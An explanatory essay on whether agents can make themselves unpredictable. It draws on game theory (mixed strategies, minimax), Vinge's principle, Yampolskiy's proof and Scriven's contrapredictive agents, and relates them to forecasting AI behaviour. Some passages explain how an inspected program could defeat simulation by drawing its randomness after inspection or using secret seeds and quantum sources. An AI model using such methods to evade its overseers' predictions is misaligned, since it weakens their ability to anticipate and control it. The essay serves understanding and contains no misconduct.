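# Can advanced agents make themselves unpredictable? Self-modification, deliberate randomness and the forecasting of behaviour

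## What it means to predict an agent

In game theory, decision theory and the study of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of some end, such as a fox, a card player, a government or a chess program. A predictor is anyone who forecasts what the agent will do, by any method. Goalkeepers try to predict strikers, banks try to predict borrowers, and a company that releases an AI system has to judge how it will behave in situations nobody has tried. An accurate forecast helps a borrower with a good record but hurts a striker, who therefore wants to be unpredictable.

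A predictor would most like to know the agent's policy, the rule that maps each situation the agent might face to an action, or to probabilities of actions. "Take an umbrella if it rains" is part of a policy, and so is "shoot left six times in ten". But predictors can seldom inspect a policy, and even the complete code of a program can be too long or complicated to work through. So they mostly study the policy indirectly.

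### Four ways to forecast

The most direct way to predict an agent is by simulation, which means running a copy of the agent, or analysing one, to see what it does. This is impossible with a striker but routine with software. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) studied reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. They ran the model ten times on every question to learn how often it would repeat its answer. One run would not have been enough, because such a model chooses its words partly by chance and a copy may answer the same question differently. Ten runs also take about ten times as much computation as one, which is manageable in a laboratory but impractical for a service that answers millions of queries.

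A predictor can also reason from the agent's goals. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, wherever the drive starts. The visitor only has to assume that the friend wants to get there, plans competently and knows the roads. One reader objected that intelligence has little to do with it, because setting a thermostat to 20°C makes the room temperature predictable even though nobody can say when the heating will switch on. That seems right, and it means that forecasting from goals works on anything that reliably corrects its course towards a fixed end.

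Goals of this kind may last only for one trip or one game. An agent's character consists of its enduring goals and dispositions, which a predictor uses to infer how it will act in new situations. Someone who has returned three lost wallets will probably return a lost phone. But this kind of inference can fail. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two different internal models of the world can fit everything an observer has seen an AI system do and still lead to different decisions once circumstances change. Even then, the observer can sometimes rule out a decision.

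Finally, a predictor can rely on statistical regularities, which are stable frequencies in many past actions, without considering the agent's goals or character. An insurer who knows what share of drivers made a claim last year can forecast this year's share without any theory of driving. In practice people mix these methods. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan's chess model, described in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, assigns each possible move a probability based on how good it is compared with the alternatives, which relates to the player's goals, and on the player's rating, which summarises past results.

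### Three things to forecast

The subject of a forecast matters as much as its method, as the children's game of matching pennies shows. Two players each choose heads or tails in secret, then reveal their coins. One player wins if the coins match, the other wins if they differ, and the loser pays the winner one penny. The player who wants a match is in effect a predictor, whose only task is to guess the other's coin.

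This matcher faces three opponents. Anna tosses a fair coin each round and shows the result. Ben does the same with a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Carl alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads.

No guess about Anna's next coin has a better than even chance of being right. The matcher can still know the exact probabilities behind her choice and predict that a long match will end roughly level. Ben's next coin is also uncertain, but a matcher who says "heads" every time will be right in about 70 rounds out of 100, gain about 40 pennies, and almost certainly finish ahead. Carl shows heads exactly as often as Anna does, so a matcher who only counts heads will do no better against him than against her, while one who notices his pattern will win every penny.

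So a forecast can aim at the single action, the probabilities behind it, or the final outcome, and success with one target does not imply success with the others. The draw is the particular result a randomizer produces when chance settles the action. A predictor can know Anna's policy without being able to predict her draws. A predictor is calibrated if events it forecasts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibrated forecasts can still be worthless. Forecasting "Heads, 50%" in every round against Carl is perfectly calibrated but uses none of the available information about what he will do.

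Knowing an opponent's goal does little to help predict whether they will choose heads or tails next in this game, because every opponent wants to win and that goal doesn't favour either choice.

Real people play more like Carl than like Anna. At Bell Laboratories in the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a relay machine to play the game against colleagues, and Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both in software in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. Shannon's machine sorted each round into one of eight situations, according to whether the human had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether the human had switched coins in between. For each situation it stored whether the human had stayed or switched the last two times. If the human had done the same thing both times, the machine bet on a third; otherwise it played at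 random. The machines usually won, even though Shannon's stored so little about each player. Hagelbarger's needed roughly twice as many relays and lost to Shannon's by about 55 to 45. In software, Shannon's won by 55.8 to 44.2 on average over ten games of 100 plays.

### Unpredictability that nobody intends

Shannon's colleagues tried to be unpredictable and failed, but many other things are unpredictable without any intention to be. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of pinball, where the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every disk it hits. An initial error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to nearly ten metres after ten hits, which is longer than the table.

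An agent can also be hard to predict simply because it is complicated. Another LessWrong post, *more on predicting agents*, imagines an agent that acts on a polynomial of degree *k* and a predictor that can only represent polynomials up to degree *j*. The predictor can in principle forecast everything the agent does if *j* is above *k*, but it will usually go wrong somewhere if *j* is below *k*. The agent is not hiding anything, and it need not be better at anything. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that a program that is less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching a part of the problem that they find hard to think about.

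Skill is the accidental source of unpredictability that has drawn the most attention. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell sent it back, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Most people cannot play that well, so they cannot predict all of its moves. Its programmers could not do so unaided either. The principle applies equally to an agent that has to approve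 the design of a smarter successor.

A novice can nevertheless foresee the result. Yudkowsky notes that when he tries to guess Kasparov's next move, he can only look for the best move he can find, and he would guess the same move for an ordinary grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief that Kasparov will win the game. That kind of forecast is almost trivial when a person plays one of today's chess programs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) puts the leading program, Stockfish, at 3652 on a computer rating list in April 2026, while the best humans are rated near 2800. Computers and people are rated in separate pools, so the comparison is rough, but if the gap is taken at face value, the human would score less than one point in a hundred games.

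This combination of less certainty about the moves and more certainty about where they lead is called Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves in that position. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players throughout the game, but your forecast of the result is completely different, because RandomBlue will sooner or later play one of the blunders to which you gave a small chance. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely against you, you should expect to lose faster, since it has probably found something you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue should make you more optimistic about your own chances.

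A predictor with unlimited computing power would see everything that follows from each move, so it could not be in this position. For any real predictor, a forecast of the outcome can contain knowledge that no list of move probabilities contains. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this idea to AI in general. Under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, it says that it is harder to predict what smarter systems will do in detail, but easier to predict where they will end up.

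### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of the pessimistic half of this. By unpredictability he means our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction and takes a few lines, which he repeated in *On Controllability of AI* (2020):

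1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Whoever can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compares chess networks that learned from Stockfish's play. The networks that predicted Stockfish's moves more accurately generally played better. One that predicted 22% of the moves had a rating of 1075, and one that predicted 40% had a rating of 1521, while Stockfish was rated 2689 in the same tournament. The pattern has exceptions, since a network that predicted 29% was weaker than one that predicted 27%. The figures also show that a player can predict many of a stronger player's moves, even when rated more than 1,100 points lower. Yampolskiy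 does not dispute this, and grants that forecasts can beat chance.

The proof's first line has to suppose that a person can predict all of the superintelligence's decisions, because predicting only a few would not make the person its equal. Even if every step holds, refuting that supposition shows only that there is at least one decision the person cannot predict. The proof doesn't show whether the unpredictable decisions are most of them or a handful, or whether they are the ones that matter.

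Being able to predict an agent's decision does not always mean being able to make that decision, because the forecast may come after the agent has done most of the work. Anyone can predict a chess champion's move once the champion's hand is on the queen. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict the answer that a reasoning model would eventually give. On test questions, the probes could decode the final answer from the second half of the layers in DeepSeek-R1 and from the last three quarters in GPT-OSS. The probes could not have answered the questions alone, because they relied on the model having already done the hard part.

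Easy domains are another exception. Arbital observes that a superintelligence can only tie at tic-tac-toe against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play the game perfectly too. Hard domains also contain some easy decisions. Regan's work on chess rests on the principle that agreeing with a computer means much less when one move clearly stands out than when many are nearly equal. If there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece, a club player can predict the strongest program's move. Yampolskiy's proof lacks the condition that Vinge's Principle includes for simple domains, although he does say that the problem is worst in novel ones.

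A predictor can also copy the agent's calculations. A reader of Arbital's entry asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its code with pencil and paper. In principle a person could, given the code and an enormous amount of time, without understanding why any move was good. A defender of the proof can answer that the predictor is the person, paper and code together, and that this whole assembly does play as well as Deep Blue. That is a fair answer, but it means the proof shows only that people cannot predict a superintelligence unaided, which is why Arbital's version of the principle says "without machine aid". Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, on fictional characters, reports Larry Niven's observation that an author can spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, while superhumanly intelligent characters remain very hard to write. Extra time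 can make up for slower thinking, but it makes up for lower intelligence only when the predictor has a procedure to follow, such as the agent's code.

People can also get better at forecasting a stronger player without catching up. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) gave four grandmasters chess positions in which AlphaZero, a self-taught program of superhuman strength, followed ideas unfamiliar from human play. The grandmasters found its move in 0%, 33%, 25% and 38% of cases. After studying its calculations, they found its move in 42%, 58%, 42% and 44% of new positions. Each player saw only twelve to sixteen positions at each stage, and some may have been harder than others, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

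The valid part of the proof is close to Vinge's Principle. A predictor who has no copy of the agent or other machine aid, and who needs the forecast early enough to use it, cannot consistently name the exact choices of a stronger agent in a rich domain. This does not rule out forecasts of probabilities or outcomes. Yampolskiy himself quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects that we could infer a good deal about the world a superintelligence would bring about from its values, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who would at least use the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

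An agent does not necessarily become harder to predict as it becomes smarter. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, but some recent measurements point the other way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to a range of language models about each of 500 cases, in kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and social-science experiments. From some of a model's responses to a case, they inferred a single number, its "degree of belief", and used it to forecast the others. For the most capable models, the forecasts ranked the responses correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. The weaker models were noisier and harder to forecast. The forecasts used a formula with only a few fitted constants, although they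 had the advantage of drawing on the model's answers to closely related questions.

An intelligent predictor isn't guaranteed to forecast well either, and familiarity with the agent can matter more than general ability. Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster to predict how often two small reasoning models would repeat an answer, and which parts of a question the answer depended on. The forecaster started with the weights of the small model it was predicting. It beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two far more capable systems that were given the same written reasoning, and used less than a ten-thousandth of their computing power. It did worse when it started from random weights.

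### Unpredictability on purpose

The agents described so far are unintentionally hard to predict. An agent that wants to be unpredictable has three options. It can use what game theorists call a mixed strategy, which sets a probability for each action and then picks one at random. It can work out what the predictor will forecast and do something else. Or it can modify itself, changing its policy, goals, memory or code so that its past behaviour is no longer a reliable guide to what it will do.

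Whether any of these makes the agent "unpredictable" depends on what is being forecast. Anna's coin, for example, defeats every forecast of her next penny but doesn't affect the forecast of her probabilities. It is therefore more useful to ask which forecasts each method defeats and which it doesn't.

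## Choosing at random on purpose

The general case for choosing at random comes from a 1928 paper on parlour games by the mathematician John von Neumann. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) explains the argument in detail. Whatever one player wins the other loses, and each picks a strategy without seeing the other's choice. To find out what the first player should do, von Neumann supposed, against the rules, that the second player knew the first one's choice and would give the most damaging reply. The first player can then work out the worst result of each strategy and choose the one whose worst result is least bad. This guarantees a minimum result even against a perfect predictor. By the same reasoning, the second player can limit how much the first player wins.

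In some games, the minimum a player can guarantee equals the limit the opponent can hold them to, so neither player needs to hide their choice. In matching pennies the two differ by two pennies, because the matcher loses a penny if the opponent knows the matcher's coin in advance and wins a penny if the matcher knows the opponent's. Von Neumann's solution was to let players use mixed strategies, in which each player draws a numbered strategy from an urn filled in chosen proportions. He proved that the minimum and the limit then always coincide, provided that the players care about their average winnings and have a finite number of strategies. This result, the minimax theorem, means that each player has a set of probabilities that the opponent gains nothing by knowing in advance.

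The best probabilities are often uneven. *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors* (Sakai, 2022) works through several versions of matching pennies from von Neumann's 1944 book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In one of them, the matcher wins two pennies instead of one when both coins show heads. Both players should show heads only 40% of the time, and the matcher gains a fifth of a penny per round on average. An opponent who kept tossing a fair coin would do worse, because a matcher who knew this could show heads every time and gain an average of half a penny per round.

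### A guard with two gates

Suppose a guard can protect only one of two gates each night. Gate A is worth 3 to an attacker and gate B is worth 1. An attacker who meets the guard gets nothing, and the guard loses whatever the attacker gets.

If the guard always stands at A and the attacker knows it, the attacker goes to B and takes 1. If the guard always stands at B, the attacker takes 3 from A. So any fixed choice the attacker knows loses at least 1 a night.

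Now let the guard stand at A with probability *p*. An attacker who goes to A gets 3(1 − *p*) on average, and an attacker who goes to B gets *p*. The guard wants the larger of these two amounts to be as small as possible. Raising *p* lowers the first and raises the second, so the best value is the one that makes them equal, which is *p* = 3/4. The guard then loses an average of 0.75 a night wherever the attacker goes, even if the attacker knows *p*.

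No other policy would do better against an attacker who also randomizes well. Such an attacker can guarantee an average of 0.75, whatever the guard does, by going to A on a quarter of nights and to B on the rest.

The guard's average loss per night depends on how much the attacker knows:

| Guard's policy | Attacker knows the policy | Attacker also learns the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 |
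| A with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| A with probability 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Always B | 3 | 3 |

A guard who tosses a fair coin is harder to forecast than one who stands at A three nights in four, just as Anna's fair coin was harder to forecast than Ben's bent one. But the guard with the coin loses twice as much, because the attacker can go to A every night. The guard's aim is therefore to choose probabilities that the attacker gains nothing by forecasting, even if other probabilities would make the guard harder to forecast.

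This protection depends entirely on keeping the draw secret. If the attacker learns each night's draw, they take 1 from B on the three nights in four when the guard is at A, and 3 from A on the other nights. The average loss is then 1.5, which is worse than the loss of 1 when the guard always stays at A. If the draw leaks only sometimes, the average loss is 0.75 plus 0.75 times the chance of a leak. This exceeds 1 when the chance of a leak is more than one in three, and the guard should then stop randomizing and stay at A.

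The probabilities can therefore be public, but the draw must stay secret until the attacker has committed to a gate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) explains that randomizing stops an opponent from deducing how a player will decide, and from finding patterns or unconscious biases in the player's past choices. He adds that the opponent must have no access to the mechanism that makes the choice, any record of the result, or any preparations the result requires. For example, if a guard draws gate B at noon and has a chair carried there at dusk, an attacker who sees the chair can infer the draw.

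The guard learns the draw too, and when it is B, may decide to stay at A just this once because the more valuable gate would otherwise be unguarded. A guard who does this every time is following the policy "always A", and an attacker who realizes this will take 1 from B every night. Superiors can also give the guard a reason to ignore the draw if they punish the guard whenever an attacker gets through A, but not for losses at B.

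The guard's choice of exactly 3/4 also needs explaining. Against an attacker who goes to A on exactly a quarter of nights, the guard loses 0.75 on average at either gate, so every policy does equally well. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* answers this by supposing that each player sees some chance that the opponent will find out their probabilities. With the two gates, even a small chance of this makes 3/4 strictly the best choice, since an attacker who found out could exploit any other figure.

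Kjeldsen reports that critics find von Neumann's solution too defensive, because it only tells players the best they can do in the worst case. That is a fair description. If a greedy attacker goes to A every night without thinking about the guard, a guard who always stands at A loses nothing, while one who randomizes loses 0.75. Randomizing protects the guard against a good predictor, but it causes needless losses when there isn't one.

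### When a copy gives the draw away

The difference between learning the probabilities and learning the draw matters in practice when the agent is a program that others can examine before they deal with it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which Bob sends a robot to play for him and Alice can pay to analyse it first. One possible robot picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3 when the game starts. Learning only these probabilities doesn't help Alice, but she wins every time if she can also predict the output of the robot's random number generator.

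Bob could instead make the random choice himself, by picking one of three robots that can each play only one action. His choice is just as random as before, but Alice can now use either kind of analysis to find out what the robot will do, because the draw took place before she looked and its result is built into the robot. An agent that expects others to inspect it should therefore make its draw after the inspection, as close as possible to when it acts.

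### A ceiling on forecasts and the price of lowering it

Many agents will want to randomize only a little. Suppose an agent takes its usual action except in a share *e* of cases, when it picks at random, with equal probability, from all *n* options, including the usual one. Overall, it takes the usual action with probability 1 − *e* + *e*/*n* and each of the others with probability *e*/*n*. If *e* is less than 1, the best forecast is the usual action, so a predictor who can't learn the draw will be right at most 1 − *e* + *e*/*n* of the time in the long run.

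With four options and *e* at 10%, this ceiling is 92.5%. Unlike the limits that come from an agent's superior skill, it applies even to a more intelligent predictor or one who has the agent's complete policy. But a little randomness lowers the ceiling only slightly. With four options, the agent would have to randomize in two-thirds of cases to lower it to 50%, and every time to lower it to 25%.

Choosing at random can leave an agent worse off. The textbook section *Randomized Strategies* points out that a decision-maker with no intelligent opponent gains nothing by randomizing. The average result of several actions is never better than the result of the best one, so when one action is plainly better, the agent does worse whenever it picks another.

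A van carrying cash can take one route that lasts 20 minutes or any of three others that last 30. If the driver picks among all four at random on 10% of trips and takes the fastest on the rest, the average journey is 45 seconds longer and a robber who knows the policy can forecast the route 92.5% of the time. Lowering the robber's accuracy to 50% adds an average of five minutes per trip. In general, for each percentage point by which an agent lowers a predictor's best possible accuracy, the agent's average result worsens by 1% of the gap between its best action and the average of the others. Here the gap is ten minutes, so each point adds six seconds.

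A cash company might willingly pay that. But the gap can be enormous when a wrong action is disastrous, as when a surgeon chooses which artery to clamp. Small departures also add up over a long task. If a plan has 20 steps and only one of four options works at each, an agent that chooses at random 10% of the time has only a 21% chance of completing the plan without a mistake.

An agent loses little by randomizing if it does so only when several options are about equally good. The cash company could switch freely between two routes that both take 20 minutes. A predictor could still forecast the decisions in which one action is much better than the rest, and these are often the most important. The exception is a decision like the guard's, in which the value of an action depends on whether the opponent foresees it. Standing at A looks clearly better than standing at B, but it loses that advantage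 once the attacker can count on the guard being there.

### Where the draw comes from

The ceiling holds only if the predictor can't work out the draw, so the source of randomness matters. People are a poor source, as Shannon's matching-pennies machine showed. Most programs use a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random.

The same seed always produces the same sequence, so a predictor who knows both the generator and the seed can compute every draw in advance. If a guard announces a 75% chance of being at A, an attacker with this knowledge can still work out where the guard will be each night, and the guard loses 1.5 a night. The attacker doesn't even have to understand the generator if they can run a copy of the program with the seed inside.

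Keeping the seed secret helps only if there are too many possible seeds to try. Programmers sometimes take the seed from the computer's clock. If the clock counts milliseconds and the attacker knows to within a second when the guard's program started, there are only a thousand candidates. The attacker can rule out some of them each night by seeing where the guard stood, and after three weeks usually only one is left.

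A generator designed for cryptography might use a secret seed of 128 binary digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A computer that tested a trillion of them per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A predictor with unlimited computing power could still try every seed, so the generator is secure only against predictors with limited power. Even that security rests on the assumption that certain calculations are hard, because nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

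Quantum hardware can generate random numbers without a seed. A simple device sends single photons towards a half-silvered mirror and records whether each one passes through or bounces off. According to standard quantum theory, nothing beforehand determines the outcome, so more information or computing power would not help a predictor. Under some interpretations of the theory, hidden facts do determine it, but these interpretations generally rule out using those facts to forecast the result.

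If a copy of an agent had its own quantum device, it would make its own draws, so running it many times would reveal the original's probabilities but not its next action. Kovařík and colleagues mention unpredictable randomness like this as one reason why someone who simulates an AI system may not learn exactly what it will do. A dishonest manufacturer could still load the device with a list of numbers and keep a copy, and an outsider who saw only the guard's movements would find this hard to detect. An opponent may also be able to read even a perfectly random result before the agent acts on it.

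### What the opponent gets to see

Computer scientists have worked out how much randomness helps against opponents with different amounts of information, mainly by studying online algorithms. These are programs that must handle requests one at a time without knowing what will come next. A typical example decides which data to keep in a computer's small, fast memory. To test such a program, researchers imagine an adversary who chooses the requests to make it perform as badly as possible compared with how the adversary would handle the same requests.

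Albers stresses in *Online algorithms*, a survey of the field, that the adversary always knows the program. Adversaries differ in whether they see the results of the program's random choices. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) distinguished three cases in *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms*.

The oblivious adversary has to choose the whole sequence of requests before the program starts. *Types of Adversaries and Their Relationships* describes it as knowing the distribution that the program uses but not the actual random choices. In the gate example, this is an attacker who knows that the guard's figure is 3/4 and has to plan a whole week of raids in advance.

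The adaptive online adversary sees what the program has done before making each new request. It must also handle each request itself immediately, before knowing how the program will respond. It is like an attacker who knows where the guard stood on previous nights but not where the guard will be tonight.

The adaptive offline adversary also sees the program's past choices, but it can wait until all the requests are in before deciding how it would have handled them. The closest equivalent is an attacker who chooses the week's targets after reading a complete log of the guard's positions, which amounts to knowing every draw.

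If the guard makes a new draw every night, past positions don't help predict the next one. An attacker who has watched the guard then takes 0.75 a night on average, the same as one who planned ahead. If the guard instead draws on Monday and keeps the same post all week, the attacker who planned ahead still averages 5.25 over the seven nights. The one who watches averages 0.75 on Monday and 1.5 on each of the other six nights, for a total of 9.75. If the guard had stood at A all week, the attacker would have taken only 7.

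Online algorithms are often in the same position as the guard who draws once a week. If a program randomly chooses a file to remove from fast memory, the file stays out until the program fetches it again, and an adversary who notices can ask for it at once. Ben-David and colleagues explain that randomness helps because it leaves the adversary uncertain of the program's moves. They show that the power of randomness is "severely limited" against an adaptive adversary like this one.

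Randomness gives no advantage against the adaptive offline adversary. In *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries*, Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020) restate the classic result for algorithms that don't run on a distributed system: if a randomized algorithm can guarantee a level of performance against this adversary, some algorithm without randomness can too. Likewise, a guard can do no better than stand at gate A every night if the attacker learns every draw.

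## Working out the forecast and doing something else

A player who tosses a fair coin still loses half the rounds of matching pennies. If Anna could work out what the matcher was about to guess, she could show the other side every time and never lose. She would need to know the matcher and have enough time to calculate, but she wouldn't need randomness.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) calls an agent contrapredictive if its strongest motive is to falsify predictions of its choice. He starts with cases where learning of a forecast leads someone to falsify it without meaning to. An insurer that turns down a driver with a terrible record reveals that it expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care and avoid one. A contrapredictive agent falsifies the forecast on purpose, and it doesn't need to hear the forecast if it can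 repeat the reasoning that produced it.

Working out the forecast has the greatest advantage over randomizing when the agent has few options. If the agent chooses at random, a good predictor will still predict its choice correctly half the time when there are two options, but only a tenth of the time when there are ten. Scriven puts the advantage at *u*/*n*, where *u* is the value of surprising the predictor and *n* is the number of options.

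### Scriven's argument

Scriven claims that under certain conditions nobody can rationally predict such an agent, however much they know about it. He assumes a rational predictor who reasons from a body of information, which includes general laws and methods as well as facts. The agent must meet three conditions:

1. It chooses rationally among at least two actions, could take any of them, and has to take one.
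2. It cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which action it takes. Suppose the best dish on a menu is worth 10 to a diner and the worst is worth 4. Surprise must then be worth more than 6, so that the diner would rather eat the worst dish unpredicted than the best one as predicted.
3. It knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what follows from it before it has to choose.

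The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor's information is true and implies that the agent will show heads. The predictor then predicts heads. The agent has the same information, so it can work out the prediction, and it shows tails. The information therefore implied something false, which true information cannot do. So either the predictor has some false information or the information doesn't imply any particular choice.

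Predictors normally protect a forecast by keeping it secret, but that doesn't help here because the agent can derive the forecast for itself. Scriven writes, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Someone could still explain the choice fully afterwards, and Scriven doesn't conclude that it has no cause. He thinks determinism should be taken to imply only that such an explanation is possible.

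The third condition is the hardest to meet in practice. A predictor who has information the agent doesn't know about can still forecast correctly. Scriven adds that such a predictor should save this advantage for when a lot is at stake, because acting on it may reveal it. An agent can also go wrong by overestimating the predictor. Suppose Carl usually alternates and heads is next, but he shows tails because he assumes the matcher has noticed the pattern. A matcher who has noticed nothing and always bets on tails will win.

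An agent may be unable to prove several predictors wrong at once. If one expects heads and another expects tails, the agent has to prove one of them right. Scriven notes that an agent with n options can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong.

One objection is that the proof covers only forecasts of exact choices, since a player can safely publish the probabilities of a good mixed strategy. Scriven replies that an agent can falsify a predicted frequency just as easily. If the predictor concludes that the agent will choose from the first half of its options 70% of the time, the agent can do so 30% of the time. Swapping the percentages doesn't work if the forecast is 50%, but the agent can then choose from that half every time.

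The reply is correct, but few agents would want to follow it. If the guard with two gates cut the share of nights at gate A from 75% to 25% just to prove a forecaster wrong, the guard's average loss to an attacker who knew the new figure would rise from 0.75 to 2.25 a night. An agent has a reason to falsify a correct forecast of its probabilities only if it values surprise for its own sake, not if it randomizes to protect something.

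### The Compatibility Premise

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) argues that Scriven's proof relies on a hidden premise. The paper first defends Scriven against a common reply, that the predictor should make a forecast and then reverse it. This reply fails because, however many times the predictor reverses the forecast, the agent can reproduce the final version and do something else.

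Lewis and Richardson's own objection concerns the amount of calculation. If a predictor fails because it runs out of time, a better one might have succeeded. To show that a choice is unpredictable in principle, Scriven needs a predictor that can finish its calculation and still gets the answer wrong, and an agent that can finish reproducing that calculation. But how much calculation each needs to do depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumes that they can both finish in the same case, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

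A simplified case shows how the premise can be false. Suppose the agent and the predictor can each finish only by tracing everything the other does, and that this takes at least one more step than the other has. If the agent has 1,000 steps, a predictor with 1,001 can follow the agent's whole calculation, including what it does when its steps run out, and will forecast correctly. If the agent has 1,002 steps and the predictor still has 1,001, the agent can work out the forecast and do something else. If both have 1,000, neither finishes and both have to guess. They can never both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

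Without the premise, two weaker claims are still true: for every possible agent there is some predictor that could predict it, and for every possible predictor there is some agent that could avoid it. Neither claim implies that some agent could avoid every predictor, just as the fact that every number has a larger one doesn't imply that there is a largest number. Lewis and Richardson think the mistake is easy to make because "both can do enough to finish" can mean either that each could finish against a given opponent or that both could finish against each other.

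They say that they can find no reason to accept the premise, and that it should be rejected because it leads to Scriven's conclusion, but they don't prove that it is false. A defender of Scriven could call that begging the question, but *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* independently supports their view. It concludes from the theory of computation that every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, and in particular for predicting its own actions. A predictor that traces an agent that is tracing the predictor is in much the same position, because its own calculation is part of what it has to predict.

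Scriven could try to avoid the Compatibility Premise by supposing that the agent has unlimited computation and can put off its choice until it has finished calculating. No predictor with a fixed limit could keep up. Lewis and Richardson accept that an agent's limit could be as high as one likes, but not that it could have no limit. If an agent can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If either one finished, its calculation would have a definite length, so the other could eventually finish too and the premise would be true. The premise could therefore be false only if both calculated for ever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle. An agent that calculated for ever would also never make the choice that the predictor was meant to forecast. Scriven's third condition rules out such delay anyway, since it gives the agent a deadline.

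### When the agent is told the forecast

An agent needs hardly any computation to defy a forecast if the predictor has to reveal it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction "green", it flashes red, and if they enter "red", it flashes green. Anyone can build such a box or write an equivalent short program, and nothing in it is random. More computing power doesn't help the predictor, because the box acts only after it receives the forecast.

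Scriven had proposed a demonstration with himself as the box. A predictor guesses at random whether he will turn his head left or right and tells him, and he turns it the other way. A sceptic may object that he could not have defied a predictor who knew everything about him. But the forecast such a predictor would have announced is also either left or right, so each random guess has an even chance of matching it. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched, and so that he has never defied the all-knowing predictor's forecast, is 1 in 1,024.

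The box is puzzling if the world is deterministic, meaning that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the laws and the complete state of the world, and so could foresee the whole future. This intelligence should be able to predict what the box will do, but the box should also be able to make that prediction false.

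Dorst explains in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that an intelligence outside the world has no difficulty forecasting the box's flash, because nobody can enter its forecast into the box. It would foresee that a predictor inside the world will enter "green" and that the box will then flash red. The predictor inside could foresee this too if it knew which forecast it was going to enter and kept its second forecast to itself. But it can't give the box a correct forecast, because whatever it enters helps to cause the flash. Determinism therefore means that the result is fixed in advance, but not that a predictor inside the world can always announce it correctly.

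Philosophers disagree about what stops an all-knowing predictor from existing inside the world. Ismael thinks it could never have enough information. Even in Newton's physics, it would have to know every force at work and that there were no others, and observation cannot guarantee the latter. In relativity, influences that could not have reached the predictor by the time it made its forecast may still reach the box before it flashes. Dorst objects that the predictor might guess the missing facts correctly. The box would still falsify its forecast, so a lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

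Dorst also compares the box to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite, running for ever if the prediction was that it would stop and stopping if the prediction was that it would run for ever. The second program has no mysterious powers, and neither does the box, which is completely predictable to anyone who doesn't have to tell it the prediction.

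### Forecasts that stay true when people know them

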